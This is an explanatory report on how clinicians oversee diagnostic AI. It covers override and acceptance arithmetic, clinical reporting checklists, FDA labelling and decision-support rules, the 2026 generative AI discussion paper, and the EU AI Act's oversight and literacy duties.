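# Human oversight of diagnostic AI: clinician override, clinician decisions as inputs, and the expertise users need

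## Override, clinician input and user expertise: the terms and how trials record them

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in medical data, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a doctor's notes, and suggests what the patient has. A health worker can usually check the suggestion and reject it before it affects the patient's care. This arrangement, known as human oversight, is a common argument for allowing such software in clinics. How much it protects patients depends on details that vary considerably between tools.

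In an invented example, a 61-year-old man has had a cough for five weeks. His family doctor suspects bronchitis and sends him for a chest X-ray. The radiologist who reads the image finds nothing that needs follow-up. The hospital's AI marks a spot in the upper right lung as a possible tumour.

The radiologist may be free to dismiss the mark with a click, or the image may go to a colleague under the hospital's rules. Software that analyses only the image has no access to the family doctor's suspicion of bronchitis. A language model that processes the whole record would have access to it, so its output could not be treated as an independent opinion. The radiologist must be able to read a chest X-ray, and it would also help her to know how often this AI marks old scars as tumours and which diseases it cannot detect.

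### The vocabulary

The man's X-ray is a case of *disagreement*, in which the clinician's own judgement and the AI output point to different diagnoses or actions. If the radiologist leaves the spot out of her final report, that is an *override*, a final decision by the clinician that goes against the AI output. If she looks again, changes her mind and reports the spot, that is *acceptance*, a final decision that follows the AI output after an initial disagreement. If she had noticed the spot herself before seeing the mark, reporting it would be agreement rather than acceptance. Either an override or an acceptance can be wrong. Establishing who was right requires a *reference standard*, an independent test or follow-up, which for this patient could be a CT scan, a biopsy or two years in which no tumour appears.

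*Clinician input* is a clinician's diagnosis, order or reasoning that the system receives as data. The doctor may supply it deliberately, by typing a working diagnosis into a box, or unintentionally through the patient record, since an order for a particular blood test reveals what the doctor suspects. Language models add a further hazard, *content steering*, in which the model adopts a clinician's suggestions and presents them as its own analysis. A doctor who types "bronchitis?" and gets back a fluent case for bronchitis may count it as a second opinion, although it mostly restates the doctor's own.

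A *reading protocol* prescribes the order in which the clinician and the AI examine a case and the rule for combining their results. The AI is a *second reader* if the clinician sees its output only after making a first judgement. It is a *concurrent reader* if the clinician can see its output while forming that judgement, in which case she may never form an unaided opinion. A *triage device* moves suspicious cases up the queue and leaves diagnosis to the clinician. An *autonomous device* issues its result without a clinician interpreting the same image or data. Nobody can override such a device at the moment of diagnosis, but whoever receives the result may decline to act on it. Some protocols also provide for *arbitration*, in which a further reader or a consensus meeting settles a disagreement.

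The *intended user* is the person who may operate the device according to its label, with any required qualification or training. *Automation bias* is accepting wrong automated advice that the user would have rejected or never reached alone. The opposite error, *automation neglect*, is giving sound automated advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers often use a *reader study*, an experiment in which clinicians judge stored cases with and without AI, to test whether training or experience protects against automation bias.

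### Why an override rate alone reveals so little

Overrides are fairly easy to count because a hospital's software often holds both the AI output and the final report, but the count is much harder to interpret.

Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree in 100 cases about whether a tumour is present. The AI is right in 55 cases and, because there are only two possible answers, the clinician's first judgement is right in the other 45. She overrides the AI in 40 cases and accepts its answer in 60. When her 40 overrides are later checked against the reference standard, 25 are correct.

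Her other 15 overrides were wrong, meaning the AI was right in those cases. The AI was right 55 times in all, so she accepted 55 − 15 = 40 of its right answers. The other 20 of her 60 acceptances were wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrides | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Clinician accepts | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

She is right in 25 + 40 = 65 cases, compared with 55 if she had always accepted the AI's answer and 45 if she had always overridden it.

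If she still makes 40 overrides and the AI still gives 55 right answers, her number of right decisions depends on which cases she overrides. If *k* of her overrides are correct, the other 40 − *k* are wrong. She then accepts 55 − (40 − *k*) = 15 + *k* of the AI's right answers, so she makes *k* + (15 + *k*) = 15 + 2*k* right decisions in total. Here *k* can be anything from 0 to 40, because the AI is wrong often enough (45 times) for all 40 overrides to be correct and right often enough (55 times) for them all to be wrong.

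| Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct acceptances | Right decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| 18 | 22 | 33 | 51 |
| 20 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| 25 | 15 | 40 | 65 |
| 40 | 0 | 55 | 95 |

An override rate of 40% is therefore compatible with a clinician who is right in 15 of 100 cases and with one who is right in 95. The row with 18 correct overrides is the expected result for a clinician who picks the 40 cases at random, since the AI is wrong in 45% of them and 45% of 40 is 18. That clinician is right less often than one who accepts every AI output.

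In general, if the AI is right in *A* of the disagreements and the clinician overrides it *O* times, *k* of them correctly, she ends up right in *A* − *O* + 2*k* cases. Her overrides improve on the AI's answers only if more than half of them are correct, and her acceptances improve on her own first judgements only if more than half of those are correct. In the example, 25 of 40 overrides and 40 of 60 acceptances are correct, so her final decisions are more accurate than both the AI's answers and her first judgements.

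The two kinds of wrong decision also call for different remedies. In the 20 wrong acceptances, she had the right answer and gave it up, which is how automation bias appears in data. The 15 wrong overrides may point to automation neglect, though anyone who overrides in good faith will sometimes be wrong. A hospital that responded to the 40% figure by telling staff to trust the AI more would reduce wrong overrides and quite possibly increase wrong acceptances.

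Real figures are harder to interpret than this example. If the 100 disagreements came out of 1,000 cases, the 40 overrides are 40% of disagreements but 4% of all cases, and a paper could report either as the override rate. The 900 cases of agreement may include tumours that both the clinician and the AI missed, which an analysis of disagreements cannot find. Many systems output a probability, so the number of disagreements depends on the chosen cut-off. With more than two possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so the subtraction above no longer works. The total of 65 also gives a missed tumour and a needless scan equal weight, although they are not equally serious for patients.

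### What a study has to record

To fill in the first table, researchers need four entries for each case: the clinician's judgement before the AI output, the AI output, the final decision and the reference standard result.

If the judgement before AI is missing, the 60 acceptances cannot be told apart from the much larger number of cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. Overrides can still be identified because the final decision differs from the AI output, which may be one reason why override rates are the figure people tend to have. A study without the final decision can only compare the AI with unaided clinicians, not show how the two work together. Without a reference standard, researchers can count overrides but cannot tell which were right.

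When AI is used as a second reader, clinicians routinely make a judgement before seeing its output, which is available to researchers if the software saves it. Concurrent reading produces no such judgement, but researchers can have the same clinicians read the same cases in a separate session without AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* roughly followed this plan. Primary care doctors and medical students judged eardrum images without help and with suggestions from a fictitious AI. Their overall accuracy was 64% unaided and 75% with the suggestions. The researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could compare accuracy on the 18 images with a correct suggestion and the 3 with an incorrect one. The gap between these sets was wider when the suggestions were shown. However, there was already a gap in the unaided session, so the three images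 were harder to begin with, and so few images are weak evidence for a claim about automation bias.

In ordinary practice the reference standard is probably the hardest entry to get. If the radiologist accepts the mark on the man's X-ray, a CT scan soon shows whether the spot was a tumour. If she overrides it, she has no reason to order the scan, and nobody finds out unless he comes back ill. The reference standard is therefore usually available for positive AI results that clinicians accept and missing for those they override. A study that keeps only the cases with a reference standard will have a skewed table.

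A randomised trial does not need the table for its main purpose. It compares patients whose clinicians had the AI with patients whose clinicians did not, and if clinicians find more early tumours with the AI, that is a reason to use it, whatever happened in each disagreement. The table matters when a hospital has less experienced staff than the trial did, or a newer version of the software. The same average benefit could come from clinicians who caught many AI errors or from clinicians who simply accepted the output of a very good AI, and how well it carried over to the new hospital would depend on which had happened.

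### What the reporting standards ask for

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what authors should disclose when they publish a study. Four such checklists cover most clinical research on diagnostic AI, each for a different kind of study.

CONSORT-AI is the checklist for randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) present it in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* as an extension of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a general checklist that dates from 1996. They surveyed 103 stakeholders, met with 31 of them for two days, and kept 14 new items that passed an 80% voting threshold. Four of these items relate to oversight.

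Under item 2a(i), authors explain the AI's intended use and name its intended users. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that the same system could in theory replace, augment or adjudicate part of a clinical decision.

Item 5(iv) covers expertise: authors state whether people worked with the AI in preparing or selecting its input data, and how skilled those people had to be. The examples given are a clinician who selects regions of a tissue slide for the AI to analyse and an endoscopist who picks clips from a colonoscopy video. According to the accompanying note, authors should also describe any user training and instructions, because otherwise it may be unclear whether an error came from the AI or from a person who departed from the procedure. A doctor's diagnosis given to the model as text would arguably fall under this item too, or under the neighbouring item on how investigators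 acquired and selected the input data. But the wording and examples concern people who prepare data and would not lead an author to think of such a diagnosis, so a trial report could satisfy 5(iv) without telling readers whether clinicians' diagnoses were part of the input.

Item 5(vi) concerns how the AI's outputs contributed to decisions. Liu and colleagues want trial reports to state the expertise and training that users needed to understand the output, and the thresholds for action. Their example is a skin cancer detector that gives a percentage probability, with a rule to cut out the lesion if the probability exceeds 80%. They also ask authors to report any discrepancy between how people made decisions and how the protocol intended them to. This is the closest that CONSORT-AI comes to covering overrides, but it can miss them. If the protocol leaves the final decision to the clinician,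 an override is not a discrepancy and does not have to be reported under this item.

Under item 19, authors report the results of any analysis of performance errors or explain why they did none. Investigators decide what counts as a performance error. A thorough analysis would give the bottom row of the first table, the cases the AI got right and wrong, but would not show what clinicians did in those cases.

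*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, the companion checklist to CONSORT-AI for trial protocols, and was published on the same day. Its 15 items include close counterparts of the CONSORT-AI ones. Item 11a(iv) covers human–AI interaction in handling input data and the expertise of users, item 11a(vi) covers how the output will contribute to decisions, and item 22 covers plans to analyse errors. The protocol is arguably more important here than the trial report, because researchers cannot go back after the trial and collect the judgements clinicians would have made before seeing the AI's output. The glossary defines human–AI interaction as the process of how users interact with the AI "for the AI intervention to function as intended". Because this definition is about operating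 the AI, a clinician's reasons for rejecting its output do not fit it easily.

DECIDE-AI is the only one of the four checklists that covers disagreement between users and the system. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) designed it, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, for the first small studies in which an AI's output affects the care of real patients. Under item 12, on human-computer agreement, authors should report how far users agreed with the system, describe any instances in which users departed from its recommendations and why, and, where applicable, describe users changing their minds because of it. In the terms defined above, the departures are overrides and the changes of mind are acceptances. The item doesn't explicitly require a count, but an author who describes every instance has counted them.

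Item 12 alone would still not fill the table, because an author can comply with it without stating who was right. Under item 13a, authors list significant errors by users or in the AI's recommendations, with their rate and apparent causes, which covers part of that gap. If they link the two items case by case, the table is nearly complete.

Vasey and colleagues also ask for more detail about users than the trial checklists do. They ask researchers to report how they recruited users (3b), what training users received beforehand (3c), users' baseline characteristics (9b) and their learning curves (14b). Item 5b covers when the AI was used in the workflow and who made the final decision, which should show whether the AI acted as a second reader or a concurrent one. The group treats users as a study population in their own right because their experience can change how well the intervention works.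 It also considered an item on users' trust in the system but left it out because there is no commonly accepted way to measure trust.

Reporting guidelines call for a description of disagreements in small early studies, which usually lack the statistical power for conclusions about efficacy, as Vasey and colleagues acknowledge. A trial with thousands of patients could provide a precise table of overrides, but the checklist for such trials has no equivalent item. In radiotherapy, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that documenting how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations should not wait until predictive accuracy is beyond doubt.

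The newest checklist is STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They added or modified 18 items from the 2015 version of STARD, and more than 240 stakeholders took part in the consensus process. Item 15d of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the test's end user and the expertise that user needs. The item is new, according to the copy of the checklist for *AUDIT-AI*, a study of AI detectors.

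Item 17a relates to clinician input, at least indirectly. It covers whether clinical information and reference standard results were available to the people who performed or read the index test, which is the test under evaluation. Item 30 is a cross-tabulation of the index test results against the reference standard results. This table shows how often the AI was right if the index test is the AI alone, or how often the final decision was right if the index test is the clinician with the AI. Neither version shows how many times the clinician and the AI disagreed or how those disagreements ended, and no other item on the checklist covers this.

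### How often published trials comply

Two reviews have compared published work with these checklists. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 randomised trials, in all fields of medicine, from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) searched the literature up to November 2024 and examined 19 trial reports and 21 protocols from primary care.

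| What authors should report (CONSORT-AI item; SPIRIT-AI item) | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Zhong and colleagues, 19 trials | Zhong and colleagues, 21 protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and intended users (2a(i); 6a(i)) | 98% | 19 (100%) | 21 (100%) |
| Interaction in handling input data, and expertise of users (5(iv); 11a(iv)) | 97% | 15 (79%) | 14 (67%) |
| How outputs contribute to decisions (5(vi); 11a(vi)) | 100% | 14 (74%) | 21 (100%) |
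| Analysis of performance errors, or a reason for its absence (19; 22) | 77% | 2 (11%) | 5 (24%) |

Much of the large gap between the reviews probably comes from the scoring. In their percentages, Martindale and colleagues counted items that did not apply to a trial as met. Their sample included chatbots for mental health, automated insulin dosing and software that sharpens images, and they classed the AI as autonomous in 22 of the 65 trials. Items about a clinician's handling of data may well not apply to some of these trials. Zhong and colleagues scored every item as yes or no, so their figures are more informative on user expertise. However, their sample of 19 trials is small, and the 95% confidence interval around the 79% runs from 54% to 94%.

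Trials can also score well even if their authors did not use the checklist. Only 10 of the 65 trials in the larger review explicitly reported using CONSORT-AI, and 3 of the 52 journals involved required or recommended it. Trials that mentioned no guideline had a median score of 84% across all items, compared with 96% for those that cited CONSORT-AI. A competent trial report would include much of the information on the checklist anyway.

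Every protocol in the primary care sample explained how the AI's output would enter into decisions, but a quarter of the trial reports did not. Only five of the 35 trials had both a protocol and a report in the sample, so the comparison is mostly between different trials and is weak evidence that reports left out what their own protocols had explained.

Even the perfect score on item 5(vi) in the 100-case table is weak evidence. A trial report could plausibly meet the item by stating that the radiologist saw the AI's mark and made the final decision, without mentioning how often she and the AI disagreed. Item 5(iv) has a similar weakness because it covers both data handling and user expertise, and reviewers give a single mark for the two. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* splits checklist items into separate signalling questions, so a trial report can pass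 on the AI's intended use but fail on its intended user.

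## What United States device labels say about readers, training and disagreement

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a say in whether a diagnostic AI goes on sale. It can also require the manufacturer to name the intended user in the labelling, the instructions and warnings that come with the device. A journal can ask researchers to describe the intended user, but it has no say in whether the product is sold.

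How much the label must contain depends on the device's class. Class I devices have to meet only the general controls that apply to every device, while class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA sets *special controls* for each type of class II device, which manufacturers must meet to sell it.

The special controls for AI that analyses radiology images include a list of labelling items. The current lists are in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations. They cover the patients the device is for, its intended user, user training, the situations in which it may fail, and test results broken down by confounders such as disease stage and imaging equipment. The radiologist in the earlier X-ray example should be able to learn from the label how often her AI marks old scars as tumours, provided the manufacturer treated scars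 as a relevant confounder.

### Four classes of image software

A *detection aid* (section 892.2070 of the regulations) marks places on an image that may be abnormal. A *diagnosis aid* (892.2060) assesses whether a lesion looks suspicious for cancer. A *combined aid* (892.2090) does both, and its class also covers fractures and other diseases. Triage devices have their own class (892.2080).

| Class | Does a clinician read every case? | Reading protocol on the label? | Training the label must describe | What the manufacturer's tests must show |
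|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection aid (892.2070) | Yes. The device does not replace "review by a qualified radiologist" | Yes | Training on the reading protocol | Readers perform better with the device |
| Diagnosis aid (892.2060) | Implied. The clinical user makes the diagnostic and management decisions | Yes | "Recommended user training" | Readers perform better with the device |
| Combined aid (892.2090) | Yes. The device does not replace "a complete clinician's review" | Yes, with how to interpret the output | Any materials or programmes on reading protocols | Readers who match the intended users perform better with the device |
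| Triage device (892.2080) | Yes. The device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" | No | Training on "appropriate use protocols" | Triage works, for example by shortening the time to review |

None of the four labelling lists has an item on disagreement. The clinician makes the diagnosis in every class, so she is free to override the AI, and the lists don't require a reason, a second opinion or a record of the override. A manufacturer could write an arbitration rule into the reading protocol, but the regulations don't require one.

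Triage devices have no reading protocol on the label because the radiologist is supposed to read the scan as she would without the software. The regulation also bars these devices from marking a location on the original image. This keeps triage separate from detection, but a radiologist who finds nothing on a flagged scan cannot see which spot triggered the flag. That makes the disagreement harder to resolve, which matters when hospitals count overrides of these alerts.

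The lists don't mention clinician input either. Labels for the three reading aids must describe the device's inputs, so a label should show whether a clinician's diagnosis is one of them. The class descriptions refer only to images, and the one for combined aids leaves "other relevant information from the image or patient history" to the clinician's judgement. This separation results from how the devices work and is not required by the special controls.

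### What the tests and training items leave out

The requirement that readers perform better with the device is the strongest protection in the three reading-aid classes, but it concerns overall accuracy. The clinician in the earlier example of 100 disagreements would count as improved even though she gave up some right answers. A manufacturer could also meet the requirement with readers who accepted every output and so exercised no oversight, as long as the AI was more accurate than they were.

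The rules for combined aids tie the test most closely to the user's expertise. Readers in the study must match the intended users in "clinical training, certification, and years of experience", so a manufacturer whose label names general physicians as the intended users cannot rely on a study of specialist radiologists. In June 2026 the FDA added a class for software that takes measurements from images and changes under a plan agreed in advance. Labels for this software must describe the "expertise needed for safe use".

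No label in the four classes has to set a minimum number of training cases or require an exam. Manufacturers of software that helps a clinician interpret an image only have to describe the training. Manufacturers of systems that guide a person in taking an image, such as the heart ultrasound device that nurses can operate, must also report usability tests showing that their training programme works.

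FDA (2023) cleared Overjet Periapical Radiolucency Assist, a dental product for detecting dark areas around the root of a tooth, under the regulation for detection aids, officially named "Medical image analyzer". That regulation refers to a "qualified radiologist", but dentists usually read dental X-rays themselves, which leaves the label to identify the reader. According to notes published with a copy of the clearance file, the correct answers for the test images came from "consensus of 3 endodontists" (root canal specialists). Such a test measures agreement with experts, which is a weaker standard than a later finding in the patient.

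The FDA has considered asking for more training and decided against it. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved detection aids from class III to class II. One commenter on the draft wanted periodic retraining of clinicians, data collection after sale when necessary, and a quality assurance process for each device. The FDA declined all three. It acknowledged that physicians might misuse the devices but judged that the label's description of users and training would effectively address this. It also noted that it had regulated these products for nearly 20 years, with no medical device reports in the last ten.

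That record is weaker evidence than it seems. People naturally file device reports when software crashes or marks the wrong image. If a radiologist sees a tumour but dismisses it because the software didn't mark it, the result looks like an ordinary missed cancer, and she may not know that the software contributed. The FDA did keep its power to order surveillance after sale under certain conditions.

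### Software outside the device rules

Classes and special controls apply only to software that counts as a device, and under the 21st Century Cures Act some decision-support software does not. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the law. Software falls outside device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

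1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health care professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

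A program that lists possible diagnoses for the man with the cough, using his symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, could meet all four criteria. It would become a device if it also analysed his X-ray. It could use the radiologist's written report without becoming a device, because FDA counts such reports as medical information.

Developers who want to avoid device regulation have a reason to build software that uses findings clinicians have already interpreted. If a radiologist misses a spot on a scan, software that works from her report cannot find it, and its agreement with her is not evidence that she was right.

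The third criterion originally suggested a list of options, and the FDA still considers that software giving a specific diagnostic output does not meet it. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. The user then sees no alternative diagnosis that might prompt them to reconsider.

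### Does the professional have the time and expertise to review?

The fourth criterion puts the argument for human oversight into law. Software can go without the FDA's controls partly because a professional can check it.

FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion because the user is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the output. It also cites automation bias, which it says increases when a situation calls for urgent action and can lead people to follow bad advice and to overlook actions the software did not prompt. The difference between urgent and routine use can be small. FDA may not enforce its device requirements for a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. An analysis in the National Law Review warns developers that "time-critical" could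 cover many health care settings.

This distinction concerns the urgency of the patient's problem, not the clinician's workload. A five-week cough is not an emergency, but the family doctor may have only a few minutes to take a history, examine the man and decide on tests. The software could therefore qualify as reviewable even if she rarely had time to review it.

The FDA defines a health care professional broadly, as anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, including physicians, practical nurses, social workers and technologists. The developer chooses the intended user from this range and should explain the software in terms that user can understand. In the agency's example of a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, the professional should have "sufficient time and training" to understand the underlying guidelines. Developers may need to do usability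 testing in some cases, but the guidance sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations users must catch.

Users also need different things from an explanation depending on how the software works. If a program matches a patient to a published guideline, a doctor can open the guideline and check whether the patient fits it. If a statistical model produced the recommendation, the developer can describe the training data and validation results, as the FDA recommends. The doctor can learn from these how often the model is wrong in general, but not whether it is wrong about this patient. The FDA also wants the output to show patient-specific information, including missing or unexpected input data, which is probably more useful for catching an individual error.

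A deeper problem with the criterion is that a doctor has most to gain from diagnostic software when a disease is outside her experience, which is also when she is least equipped to judge the software's reasoning. Her review can still help, because confirming a diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it. A family doctor who would never have considered a rare lung disease may know which test would rule it out. But she can do that only for diseases the software suggests, so she could miss a correct diagnosis that isn't on its list.

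### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which composes new text or images, is a poor fit for a label that describes fixed inputs and outputs. It can accept open-ended questions, answer similar questions differently and change when an outside supplier updates the underlying model. In 2026 the FDA granted Breakthrough Device designation to two generative AI products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The designation speeds up development and review but does not clear a product for sale.

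The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is a discussion paper. The agency says it is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches in it. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has since said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to the same commentary on Mondaq.

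The paper ranks the risk of a generative AI function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, for which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels. Applied to the man with the cough, they might look like this:

| Level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | The software gives his estimated risk of lung cancer |
| Action-directing | It tells him to get a CT scan this week |
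| Action-taking with professional supervision | It orders the scan while a doctor supervises |
| Fully autonomous | It orders the scan with no doctor involved |

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the two axes to an existing international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and reasons that harm becomes more probable as oversight decreases. That is plausible, but supervision reduces risk only to the extent that the supervisor stops errors, and a doctor who approves every order stops none.

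The FDA is considering a competency assessment for devices before sale, "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The argument is that examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning and then watch her practise, rather than testing her on every patient she might meet. A device would similarly go through benchmarking, which means non-clinical tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and then clinical confirmation with real or realistic cases.

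One form of clinical confirmation is *shadow deployment*, in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. With patient follow-up, it can show how often clinicians and the AI disagree and who is right. It cannot show whether clinicians override the AI in the right cases, because they decide without its output. Another method that Lenz lists, a prospective study, could show this if the clinicians used the output.

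Lenz says the analogy with clinicians also includes periodic re-evaluation. In 2020 the FDA rejected periodic retraining for people who use detection aids. Six years later it is considering regular checks on the software, and may accept more uncertainty before sale in return. Lenz notes that the agency has previously been reluctant to make that trade.

The paper also treats patients and professionals differently. According to the paraphrase in National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, this is because a professional may be better placed to recognise a questionable output and compare it with other clinical information, whereas a patient may rely on it more heavily. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that professionals catch enough errors to make a product safe. The commentary on Mondaq reports that the FDA recognises users may trust generative AI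 too much because it sounds authoritative. Licensed clinicians can make that mistake too.

### Who should answer for errors

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the business side of the argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It objects to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default, arguing that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It thinks the rating should depend on how the output leads to clinical action, including "the presence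 and qualifications of any human reviewer" and the urgency of the decision.

The Chamber also rejects broad claims of "competency". It would rather have manufacturers test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and report where the software is unreliable. This seems better for human oversight, because a doctor who knows that a program often misses a particular disease can check for that error, whereas she can't learn where to look from a general finding of competence.

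Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is partly consistent with the discussion paper's proposal for files on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products run. Under that proposal, the device's sponsor would remain responsible for demonstrating safety and effectiveness (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

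Even a product that evidence before sale shows to be safe on average will give some wrong answers, and the clinician has to notice them. Under the Chamber's position, having a qualified reviewer could count towards a lower risk rating. If that rating reduced the evidence a manufacturer had to provide, the manufacturer would benefit from a safeguard that hospitals staff and pay for. The case for requiring less evidence would be stronger if the manufacturer had to show how often such reviewers catch the product's errors and how often they reject its correct answers.

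## What European and British rules require of the person overseeing the device

The FDA's special controls bind manufacturers and leave hospitals to decide how their staff use a device. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering artificial intelligence in every sector, places duties on both. Under the Act, the *provider* is whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. For diagnostic AI, these are usually the manufacturer and the hospital, although a hospital that builds a tool for its own use is also a provider.

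The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. That requirement does not yet apply to medical devices, because in July 2026 the EU postponed it to August 2028.

### Which diagnostic software counts as high-risk

Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) sets out two conditions that make a medical AI high-risk. It must be a medical device, or a safety component of one, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and the MDR must require it to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. A sister regulation, the IVDR, covers laboratory tests in the same way. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some in the lowest risk class, may avoid the high-risk classification, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Software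 that marks possible tumours on a chest X-ray would almost certainly be high-risk.

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes, are harder to classify. Some assessments have concluded that a scribe may not be a medical device if a doctor reviews its draft, though Legal 500 describes a push towards treating scribes as devices. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* notes that in Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) takes the more lenient view of products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Planned review by a clinician helps to keep these products outside device law, as it does under the FDA's exemption for some decision-support software.

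### What the manufacturer must provide

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the manufacturer to supply instructions for use that the hospital can understand. They cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. The manufacturer has to give results for particular groups of patients only "when appropriate", and to describe any features that help explain an output only "where applicable", though both would help in a disagreement.

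The instructions must also specify the input data when appropriate. The Act defines input data broadly enough to include a doctor's working diagnosis, so the instructions for a language model might disclose that the model uses one. But no item specifically requires the manufacturer to warn that the output is then no longer an independent opinion.

*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text, concerns design. The manufacturer must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

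- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops safely.

Article 14 lists automation bias but not automation neglect, and it only requires the manufacturer to enable users to be aware of the bias. A warning on the screen might be enough, and the article does not require the manufacturer to show that users who read the warning reject more wrong outputs.

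The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. For example, the software could hide the AI's mark until the radiologist has recorded a first judgement, or the instructions could require another radiologist to settle each disagreement. Hospitals must take steps to use the system according to its instructions, so a manufacturer could in effect make this arbitration compulsory, but the Act does not oblige it to.

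### What the hospital must provide

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A radiologist who could reject the device's marks only with her manager's permission would arguably lack the authority. Competence is harder to judge because Article 26 does not prescribe a qualification, a number of training cases or an exam.

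The manufacturer also has some responsibility for training. Article 9, on risk management, requires it to consider what knowledge and experience to expect of the deployer and to provide training where appropriate (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the manufacturer assumes that users will be experienced chest radiologists and the hospital assigns trainees, the hospital has to notice the mismatch.

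Hospitals must also monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents, which include malfunctions that lead indirectly to death or serious harm to health. If a radiologist misses a cancer because she trusted a wrong AI result, the miss could qualify, but only if someone traces it to the software.

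Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to promote *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. It would therefore cover a hospital whose doctors use a general-purpose chatbot at work, even if the chatbot is not a medical device.

### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the postponement. It took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The regulation's preamble attributes the problems with the original timetable to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

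Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III (the Act's list of sensitive uses) and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

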